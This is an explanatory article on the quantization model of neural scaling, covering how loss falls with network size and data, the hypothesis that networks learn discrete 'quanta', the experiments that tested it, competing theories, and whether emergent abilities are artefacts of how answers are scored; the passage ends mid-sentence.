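# Are AI capabilities made of many small mechanisms? The quantization model of neural scaling

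## What does the quantization model claim?

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of what artificial neural networks learn and why large networks trained on a lot of data perform better than small ones trained on little. According to the theory, a network's knowledge and skill consist of a very large number of discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not learned at any moment. A better network is one that has learned more of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). It was mainly meant for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

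### Prediction, loss and scaling laws

To build a language model, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make similar predictions slightly better next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on enormous collections of text, and developers then refine the result for particular uses. The quantization model concerns pre-training, which limits its reach somewhat because recent improvements have come increasingly from the later refinement and from extra computation at the time of use.

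For every position in a text, the network produces a probability for each token that might come next. The penalty for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The average of these penalties over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Some loss will always remain, because nobody could predict every word of a novel with certainty. The part that further learning could remove is called the reducible loss.

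Loss falls in a regular way as networks grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, the loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of the network multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the network was small or large. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly a 9,000-fold increase in parameters. When data was the limiting factor, the loss fell in proportion to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made very little difference.

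A relationship of this form is a power law, and researchers call these ones scaling laws. The power at which the loss falls is the scaling exponent. Developers rely on scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, but the laws were found by measurement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may break down beyond the range anyone has tested. A theory of where they come from would make it easier to judge how far to trust them.

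### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Tests of particular abilities have often shown less regular improvement. *Emergence* (2025) traces the use of the concept for language models to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical test of such an ability, models do no better than chance until they reach some threshold size, and much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. Some of the jumps come from the scoring method. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a follow-up study found that improvement on some of Wei's examples becomes gradual when answers are scored on a more continuous scale than right or wrong.

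Michaud and colleagues set out to explain both patterns together. The patterns seem hard to reconcile because the same network, trained on the same objective, produces both. If a network acquires an ability all at once, we would expect its loss to drop visibly at that point, but the measured curves show no such drops.

According to the quantization model, each sudden gain is real but affects only a tiny fraction of predictions. Suppose that learning to continue a numbered list helps on one prediction in ten thousand and lowers the loss on each of those predictions by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph. If thousands of such gains arrive at different times, the average loss falls smoothly, while a test that depends on one of them shows a jump.

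### The three conjectures

Michaud and colleagues state the theory as three conjectures, which together make up the Quantization Hypothesis. In plain words:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a set of separate computations, skills and pieces of knowledge. These are the quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta are more useful than others for reducing loss, so there is a natural order among them, the Q Sequence. A network trained as well as possible learns them in that order, and making it larger or training it longer takes it further down the list.
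3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency of a quantum is the fraction of predictions in the training data on which it helps.

A quantum may be the ability to recall a fact, carry out an algorithm or perform some other basic skill. For example, a network that has learned the general rule of incrementing a number will predict 7 after a list of items numbered 1 to 6, whether the text is a recipe, a contract or a software manual. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small language model's correct predictions by the parts of the network that seemed to produce them. One group consisted of predictions that continued number sequences, though the correct number varied.

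By contrast, knowing the birthplace of an obscure nineteenth-century botanist helps only in the few passages that mention it, perhaps one prediction in ten billion. In a training set of 300 billion tokens, that comes to 30 predictions, compared with 30 million for the numbered list at the rate assumed above. The quantization model treats both as quanta, although people would ordinarily call continuing a list a skill and the birthplace a piece of trivia. List continuation is near the top of the Q Sequence, and the birthplace is very far down. A small network would therefore learn to continue lists but never learn the birthplace, while a much larger one, with more training, might learn both.

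One can write down what a network has learned as a string of ones and zeros, with a digit for each quantum, from most to least useful. If networks learned quanta in any order, two networks with equally many ones could behave very differently, and one would need the whole string to work out the loss. Under the second conjecture, networks learn quanta in order of usefulness, so all the ones come first and the number of quanta learned is enough to work out the loss.

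The third conjecture explains the shape of the loss curve. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the use frequencies of quanta follow a power law, much as word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few words extremely common and a vast number rare. The use frequency of the quantum at rank k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)) for some positive number α. The reducible loss then falls as a power of the number of quanta learned, with α as the exponent. For one family of language models, the measured loss curve would imply that α+1 is about 1.08, so a quantum with ten times the rank is used about one twelfth as often.

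The conjecture about discreteness is the riskiest of the three. Michaud and colleagues also thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete underneath.

### One quantum or several

The simplest version of the mathematics assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, but predictions in real text usually depend on several. For example, to complete "The botanist was born in the town of" correctly, a network needs to have learned the birthplace. A network that hasn't can still improve its guess by learning that a capitalized name comes next, and improve it further by learning to narrow the choice to towns in the right country.

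Michaud and colleagues borrowed the terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. It is polygenic if several quanta affect it, as many genes affect a person's height. As networks grow, the loss on a monogenic prediction should drop once, when the network learns that quantum. The loss on a polygenic prediction should fall in several stages, which will blur into a gradual slope if there are many quanta. Most of the predictions that Michaud and colleagues inspected improved at more than one scale, so on their theory most tokens are polygenic.

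The same reasoning applies to whole tests. If a test draws on quanta scattered widely along the Q Sequence, scores should rise gradually as networks grow. If it depends on one quantum, or on several that lie close together, scores should jump, which would account for emergence. Michaud and colleagues also suggested that someone who could estimate how often a skill would help with prediction in the training text could forecast when networks will acquire it. Making that estimate would be hard, because it requires knowing what the skill consists of before any network has it.

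### Where the idea came from

The name alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the more common meaning of "quantization" in machine learning, which is storing a network's parameters at lower numerical precision. In a short talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) cheerfully admitted that the label was grandiose. The comparison is partly apt, since both theories describe something that looks continuous from a distance but is made of discrete pieces. However, Planck's theory gave a formula for the size of an energy quantum, whereas the Quantization Hypothesis doesn't specify how big a piece of knowledge has to be to count as one quantum.

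A second precursor is *Society of Mind*, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described minds as collections of "agents", each mindless on its own. Michaud and colleagues thought quanta might be such agents. They hoped that describing networks at this middle level could connect the small-scale details of training to the performance of the whole network, much as statistical physics connects the motion of molecules to the pressure of a gas.

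The most recent source is a suggestion by Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda (2022) analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on such tasks can show "grokking", in which they first memorize their training examples and then, much later, suddenly become able to solve new ones. Nanda connected this with what he called phase changes, in which a network's performance on a task stays poor for a while, improves rapidly and then levels off.

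He also suggested why phase changes should be common. Many computations inside a network need several parts that are of little use separately. While all the parts are crude, improving any one of them barely reduces the loss, so training improves them slowly. As each part improves, the others become more useful, so progress speeds up until the computation is complete. Nanda speculated that large networks contain a great many such computations, that each forms in its own phase change, and that the overall loss curve looks smooth because it is the sum of them all. Scaling laws might then reflect the statistics of the whole collection. His evidence came mostly from toy problems. In one, the network had to learn ten separate rules, and each rule showed its own phase change.

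Michaud and colleagues acknowledged Nanda's influence. They added the power law in use frequencies, which turns a suggestion about smoothness into a prediction about the shape of the curve. Marcus Hutter had already published a similar theory in 2021, in which a system learns each discrete feature as soon as it appears once in the data, and Zipf-like frequencies lead to a power law. Michaud and colleagues required many appearances instead of one, extended the argument from the amount of data to the size of the network, and looked for signs of quanta in real language models.

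Researchers still build on the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a network design that can express more kinds of computation will learn more tasks from the same number of parameters and tokens. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the idea that a network suddenly acquires reusable computations, but let the order in which it learns them depend on difficulty as well as frequency.

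### Mechanisms and capabilities

A mechanism is an identifiable part of a network's computation that produces some of its behaviour. The induction head, a well-studied example, helps a network continue repeated text. When the first fragment of an unusual surname reappears on a page, the induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If the Quantization Hypothesis is true, every quantum a network has learned corresponds to a mechanism of this kind, though perhaps a much less tidy one.

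A capability is something a network can do, usually established by testing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, so neither one lucky answer nor the name of a test is enough to establish a capability. Such a definition describes only behaviour and leaves open what produces it.

People often mean more. They see a network do well at addition, percentages and word problems, conclude that it has arithmetic skill, and then cite that skill to explain the scores and to predict how the network will do on new problems. Used this way, arithmetic skill is a capability construct, a general ability that people infer from test scores and use to explain them. Psychologists treat human intelligence similarly. The practice also matters outside research because regulators have taken an interest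 in evaluating what models can do, as Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024).

An explanation of this sort seems to require something inside the network that it refers to, and the quantization model makes it harder to say what that is. If the model is right, arithmetic skill might consist of thousands of quanta: adding single digits, carrying a one, recognizing that "how many are left" calls for subtraction, remembering that 12 × 12 = 144. A network would have acquired them at different times, and a slightly smaller network would lack some of them. One quantum, or a handful, might still account for most of the skill. If not, there may be no single mechanism that "arithmetic skill" refers to.

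## How can many sudden gains add up to a smooth curve?

If a network learns very many quanta at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly almost regardless of the details. Getting a power law, or the right exponent, takes more specific assumptions. Michaud and colleagues make a few such assumptions, which lead to definite predictions about how the loss should fall as networks, datasets and training runs grow.

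### From use frequencies to a power law

The derivation covers the simple case in which each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Number the quanta 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order of the Q Sequence. The use frequency of quantum k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The denominator, ζ(α+1), is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k. Dividing by it makes the use frequencies add up to 1.

Now suppose that a prediction that depends on quantum k has a loss of b before the network learns the quantum and a lower loss of a afterwards, and that a and b are the same for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the predictions that depend on them and b on all the others. Its average loss is

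L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

The first term would remain even if the network learned everything. The second is the reducible loss, which equals the gain per use multiplied by the combined use frequency of all the quanta the network still lacks. For large n, an integral closely approximates the sum, and the result is

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^(−α).

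If α = 1, for example, use frequencies fall as 1/k². The quanta after the 10th then account for about 6% of predictions and those after the 100th for about 0.6%, so learning ten times as many quanta leaves a tenth of the reducible loss. Language models seem to have a much smaller α. Michaud and colleagues took α = 0.083 from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At that α, learning ten times as many quanta removes only about 17% of the reducible loss.

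The formula also implies that when a network that has learned n quanta learns the next one, its remaining reducible loss falls by a fraction of about α/n. With α = 0.083 and n = 1,000, that is less than one part in 10,000.

Each use of a quantum brings the same gain if every quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case with unequal gains, in which a network without the relevant quantum gives the token a probability equal to its overall frequency, while a network with the quantum predicts it with certainty. Rarer quanta then bring larger gains per use, and the reducible loss contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n.

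This correction, which Michaud and colleagues describe as small, isn't very small when α is as low as 0.083. With a million quanta learned, the curve's slope would imply an exponent of about 0.048 rather than 0.083. Working out α from a loss curve therefore requires an assumption about how the gain per use varies with rarity.

### Parameters, data and training steps

Researchers can count a network's parameters and training data, but not the number of quanta it has learned, n. Relating n to parameters and data takes further assumptions.

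To derive how loss scales with parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that the network learns quanta in the order of the Q Sequence until its capacity is full. A network with N parameters then holds about N/C quanta, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α).

To predict how loss falls with more data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it, and that neither network size nor training time limits what it learns. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k uses of quantum k. The last quantum the network learns, n, satisfies D × p_n = τ, so n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The reducible loss is then proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

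That argument applies when a network goes over the same dataset many times. If it sees each example only once, the number of training steps may be the limit instead. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k, since rarer quanta influence each parameter update less. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T × n^(α+1) steps, and the exponent for steps is again α/(α+1).

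The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because quanta later in the sequence are rarer, so each takes more data to learn than the ones before it but the same number of parameters. With α = 0.4, learning twice as many quanta takes twice the parameters but about 2.6 times the data.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful even as approximations. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, whereas in their model extra parameters only make room for more quanta. They also treat the quanta as independent, though some presumably build on others. But the assumptions predict that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), and researchers can test this without identifying any quanta.

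### An artificial task with known quanta

Michaud and colleagues first tried the derivation on multitask sparse parity, a task they designed themselves, choosing what the quanta would be. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input consisted of 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was a 1, and its position indicated which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three task bits, whose parity was the correct answer, and the network had to learn which three they were.

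Parity suits the purpose because someone who knows two of the three bits still can't guess the parity better than chance.

The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. In another set of runs, they gave the network fresh examples at every step and tracked its progress.

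On each subtask, the loss stayed level and then dropped steeply. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. Networks also learned each subtask only when network size or dataset size was above a rough threshold. The curves for network size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because the parameters' random starting values affected which subtasks a network learned.

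The exponents matched the theory less well. The time taken to learn a subtask was proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 in the number of steps, while the theory predicted 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute the steeper curve to the shorter learning times, but by their formula, these would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may account for some of the rest. A network that has learned all 500 has no reducible loss, so its curve must eventually fall faster than it would with infinitely many subtasks.

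They repeated the experiment with other values of α, in 467 training runs, and found further deviations. The exponent for parameters was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large, which may mean that size also affects how easily a network learns. For small α, the exponent for data was well above the prediction, probably because they had stopped each run when its average loss on new examples was lowest, before the network had finished learning subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with the dataset roughly as predicted.

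The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can produce a smooth power law in a real network. Its support for the predicted exponents is weaker, since they were noticeably off even though the data had exactly the structure the theory requires.

### How many examples does it take?

Marcus Hutter's earlier *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent for data more simply. It assumes that each example contains a single feature that determines the correct answer, and that seeing a feature once is enough to learn it. The expected error is therefore the chance that the next example contains an unseen feature. If the feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α+1, the error falls approximately as D^(−α/(α+1)), though Hutter found that a power law fitted such curves only reasonably well.

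Changing the number of examples needed from one to τ doesn't change the exponent, since τ only rescales D, but it does reduce the role of luck. When a feature is expected to appear once in a dataset, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. If a network needs 100 examples of a feature and the dataset is expected to contain about 150, it will almost always get enough. The loss curve for a single training run should therefore be much smoother in the version by Michaud and colleagues.

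In both models, the shape of the curve depends on treating the features as separate items on a list. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data in which small units combine into larger ones according to nested rules. Once a network has learned the lowest level, the levels above become easier to learn. In the basic version of this task, the error follows a single S-shaped curve, with most of the improvement around one dataset size.

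The exponent does not depend on how suddenly a network learns each item. Suppose the loss on an item declined gradually with the number of examples of it that the network had seen. The loss on every item would follow the same decline, only later for rarer items, and the total loss would still be proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)), provided that the loss on each item fell faster than the total. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) reached the same condition for a model in which networks learn each piece gradually. So comparing the predicted exponents with measured ones tests the list of items and the power law in their frequencies, but not the conjecture that a network has either learned a quantum or not.

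### The measured exponents of language models

Kaplan and colleagues' exponents for language models don't satisfy the predicted relation. Their parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of about 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues' Pythia results have the opposite problem, with a measured exponent below the predicted one. They measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 from six models, after leaving out a seventh, larger model that didn't fit the trend. That implies an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but the training curves gave values between 0.037 and 0.06.

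However, these figures are a poor test of the theory, because they describe how the total loss falls and the theory concerns only the reducible part. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), failing to account for the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.7 is irreducible. If the remaining 0.8 falls with an exponent of 0.34, the total falls with an exponent of only about 0.11.

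The best-known measurement that separates the two is by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the irreducible loss and A, B, α and β are also constants to be fitted. They reported exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The quantization model predicts 0.25 for data. Michaud and colleagues noted that the reported value was slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents, which several other theories predict. They thought the published measurements as a whole were too messy to support or contradict their model.

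The comparison looks worse for the model after Hoffmann's formula is corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published plots and found that the reported formula didn't fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had distorted the published constants. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the team probably did fewer than 500. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the same account of the error and adds that, after the correction, this method's results agreed with those of two other methods Hoffmann's team had used.

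The new fit gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is below the measured value by about five times the uncertainty. Equal exponents would fit well. The model could be reconciled with the fit by assuming that quanta further down the Q Sequence take up more parameters, which would lower the parameter exponent relative to the data exponent. But nobody has measured how many parameters a quantum takes up, so the assumption would be chosen only to fit the result.

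The choice of exponent also affects what we infer a network has learned. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, a quantum with ten times the rank is used about one twenty-second as often, compared with one twelfth for Pythia. Learning would then be much more concentrated in the most frequently used quanta, which affects how much of a capability one mechanism could explain.

### Combining size and data in one formula

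Chinchilla's formula adds a term for network size to a term for data, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. The quantization model contradicts this, because a network with room for only 1,000 quanta gains nothing from having enough data to learn 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of web text. The networks went over the same text 16 to 64 times. Extra data helped large networks more than small ones, contrary to Chinchilla's formula.

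Xu and colleagues compared that formula with one based on the quantization model, as Michaud had developed it in a 2026 essay:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of tokens in the dataset, not counting repeats. When data is plentiful, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent α. When the network is very large, the first term vanishes and the exponent for data is α/(1+α), as in the original derivation. In between, both the number of parameters and the amount of data limit the network's performance.

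They also proposed a formula of their own, SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The extra constant, ρ, determines how sharply the formula switches from one limit to the other. With a large ρ, only the scarcer resource matters. With ρ = 1, SoftQ is the same as the formula based on Michaud's essay.

The table shows each formula's typical error, in units of loss. The middle column of errors comes from fitting the formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and using them to predict the runs with 400 million. The last column comes from fitting them to another research group's runs.

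| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Predicted runs | Other group's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.0265 | 0.0311 | 0.0404 |
| Quantization model | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 | 0.0238 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0079 |

The quantization model's formula roughly halved Chinchilla's error with one constant fewer, which is a real success for the model. It's weaker evidence for quanta, because the improvement comes from letting size and data interact, which other theories also allow. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with such an interaction in 2020 without referring to discrete skills. If ρ equals 1+α, SoftQ becomes a version of their formula with an added term for irreducible loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula in which size and data interact. On one large collection of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger networks was about a third of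 Chinchilla's, although it was hardly better for the most distant extrapolations.

The fitted constants are also a reason for caution. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula based on the quantization model and obtained an α of 0.14 from their own runs and 0.50 from the other group's. The irreducible loss was 0.23 in one case and 2.32 in the other. When they left out the runs with 400 million tokens, the irreducible loss fell almost to zero, which would mean that an ideal predictor could predict almost every word on the web. A formula can evidently predict the loss well over a small range and still give implausible values for the quantities it is supposed to describe. The networks and datasets were also tiny by current standards, and training repeatedly on the same text is a special case.

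### The same curve from other theories

Even a perfect match between predicted and measured exponents wouldn't establish that networks acquire discrete skills, because theories that don't involve discrete skills also lead to power laws. One of the most influential, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, treats learning as the approximation of a smooth function. Real data has many measurable features, but they vary together, so the data lies close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. For example, a photograph of a rotating cup has millions of pixels, but one number, the cup's angle, describes how the image changes.

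A network with more parameters can divide the manifold into smaller regions and fit the function more closely in each. If the manifold has d dimensions, each of N regions has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). Brill explains that the squared error then falls as N^(−2/d) if the network fits a constant in each region, and typically as N^(−4/d) if it fits a sloping plane. The power law comes from geometry, and every added parameter improves the approximation slightly. With sloping planes, an exponent of 0.35 would correspond to a manifold of about 11 dimensions.

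The same argument applies to data, since more examples also cover the manifold more finely. The exponents for parameters and data should therefore be equal, and the corrected Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37 roughly agree with that. The manifold theory does better than the quantization model on this test. Its connection to language is less obvious, however, because there is no agreed way to measure the dimension of the manifold of English sentences.

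Other theories start from kernel methods, which build a function out of a fixed set of patterns and learn only how much of each to include. The strengths of these patterns make up the kernel's spectrum. Strong patterns are easier to learn than weak ones, so if the strengths follow a power law, the error does too. Like the quantization model, these theories involve a long list of items of decreasing importance. But a pattern may extend over every possible input, and the learner gets its amount right gradually, so a pattern need not correspond to anything we would call a skill. The main weakness of these theories is that they fix the patterns in advance, whereas language models develop their own ways of representing grammar and meaning during training.

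Brill combines the manifold theory and the quantization model using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed connections form clusters. The possible inputs can be pictured as a vast grid, where two neighbouring inputs are connected if the same function can handle both. With few connections, the grid breaks up into many separate clusters, but above a critical number of connections, one giant cluster dominates. Close to the critical point, clusters come in every size, and their sizes follow a power law.

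In Brill's model, each separate cluster is a quantum, and the giant cluster is a manifold of the kind that Sharma and Kaplan describe. The two theories would then apply to different kinds of data. The model also explains the power law in use frequencies, which Michaud and colleagues assume. For data with many dimensions, it gives α = 1, and therefore exponents of 1 for network size and 0.5 for data.

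Both values are well above the corrected Chinchilla exponents. Brill suggests that language models may not yet learn as efficiently as they could, and that a network's effective size may grow more slowly than its number of parameters. Under one conjecture about this growth, the first exponent would fall to about 0.39, close to the measured 0.35. Brill tested the predictions only on simulated clusters, using a simple method that predicts each value from the nearest known one. The predictions held up well in these tests, but the model does not imply that language is near the critical point.

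A theory by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, makes more precise predictions without mentioning skills. It starts from the fact that words further back in a text still help to predict the next one, but less and less. A network can use a word n tokens back only if there is enough training data to distinguish the real connection between tokens that far apart from chance coincidences.

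Two measurable properties of a text determine how fast the loss falls as the dataset grows. First, the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β). Second, a predictor that sees the n preceding tokens has some uncertainty about the next one, and the gap between that uncertainty and its minimum shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). In a dataset of D tokens, correlations that arise by chance have a size proportional to D^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to this gives the greatest usable distance, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The reducible loss is the gap that remains at that distance, so it falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

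Cagnetta and colleagues measured β directly from word counts and estimated γ using trained language models. The predicted exponent was 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they trained networks on different amounts of each text, the measured exponents were consistent with the predictions over most of the range for the stories and all of it for Wikipedia. By their account, doubling the number of children's stories lets a network use about one and a half times as much preceding text.

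This is a harder test than any the quantization model has passed, because the theory it tested had no adjustable constant to fit to the loss curve. The quantization model could match the same exponents by setting α to 0.23 for the stories and 0.16 for Wikipedia, but nobody has independently measured use frequencies precisely enough to check those values. The experiments were small, though, and their greatest usable distance was only a few tens of tokens. The theory also covers only data and makes no prediction about the number of parameters.

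It doesn't rule out quanta either. A network might learn to use more distant words one skill at a time, with each skill linking a particular kind of word to something earlier in the text. The loss curve would look the same if the network instead improved at everything gradually.

A more radical alternative is that the exponent depends little on the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reviews recent work in which power laws appear even though the data contains none, and proposes that general features of how networks learn determine the exponents. On this view, the ideal balance between a network's depth and width leads to an exponent of one third for parameters, which is again close to the measured 0.35. Changing the training text would raise or lower the loss at every scale but leave the exponent unchanged.

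The quantization model implies the opposite, since texts with different distributions of use frequencies should give different exponents. The two texts Cagnetta and colleagues studied seem to differ in this way, but the gap between their predicted exponents, 0.044, is only about one and a half times the combined uncertainty. A clearer test would compare texts that differ much more, such as computer code and conversation.

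## Do language models acquire skills in discrete steps?

Measured scaling exponents can't show whether networks learn each skill suddenly or gradually, because the exponents would be the same in either case. Researchers have therefore studied how performance changes on single tokens and narrow tasks, and what happens inside a network while its performance seems not to change.

### Loss on individual tokens

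Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text held back from training and recorded the loss on every token. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They could then plot how the loss on any token changed with model size.

The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues took this as a sign that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta help predict them. Some curves were much smoother than others, presumably because those predictions use more quanta.

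The losses also cover a wide range, instead of falling into two groups as they do in multitask sparse parity, where a network has either solved a subtask or not. The most common loss by far was close to zero, and larger models reached it on more tokens, but most of the average loss came from tokens to which the model gave a probability of roughly 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000. This is only weak evidence against quanta, because some words are harder to predict than others even for an ideal reader, so losses would vary in any case. But language is much messier than the simple case in the derivation, which allows only two values of the loss.

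The polygenic reading may be too convenient for the theory. Any falling curve can be described as a sum of enough small steps, so a gradual curve can't count against quanta if the theory allows as many of them per token as are needed to fit the curve. Michaud and colleagues admitted that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is smooth underneath. In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud worried that polygenic tokens add "epicycles" to the theory, like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to save the idea that all heavenly motion is circular.

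The sharp curves are also weaker evidence for discrete steps than they appear, because each Pythia model is, on average, about 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one. If the loss on a token declined steadily over a doubling in size, and the whole decline fell between two neighbouring models, the plot would show a single sudden drop.

### Training the same model again

Luck could also produce a sharp drop. A number called the seed determines the random values at which a network's parameters start and the order, usually random, in which the training text arrives. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size and warned that some apparently monogenic tokens might show sharp drops because of noise.

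Michaud's 2026 essay describes a check on this, using versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained with other seeds. If a token is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum, each version should have either the high loss from before the drop or the low loss from after it. On many tokens where the loss had seemed to drop sharply, these versions had losses in between. Some of the theory's best examples of monogenic tokens therefore weren't monogenic, either because they depend on several quanta or because the network learned what it needed gradually.

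### Can the scoring create a jump?

The token curves measure loss, which can reflect slight improvements, but most of the famous examples of emergence came from tests that score a whole answer as right or wrong. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump.

If an answer is ten tokens long and a network gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

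| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

On a 100-question test, a network in the first row would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability entirely, even though it gets half of every answer right (last column).

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, the share of correct answers jumped at the largest model sizes. The researchers then scored the same outputs by how many token insertions, deletions or replacements it would take to correct them, and the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest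 models got more answers exactly right than they would by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. These networks improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error. They concluded that the published examples of emergence may have been artefacts of measurement, but did not rule out that language models can gain abilities suddenly.

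Their derivation starts from the probability of the correct token, which doesn't fully determine what a network will write. A network often outputs whichever token it ranks highest, and a token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured how often the correct token is among a network's k highest-ranked guesses. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this fraction fell as a power of the number of parameters, S, for values of k up to about 100. If each token in an answer is independent of the others, the chance of getting N tokens in a row right is then

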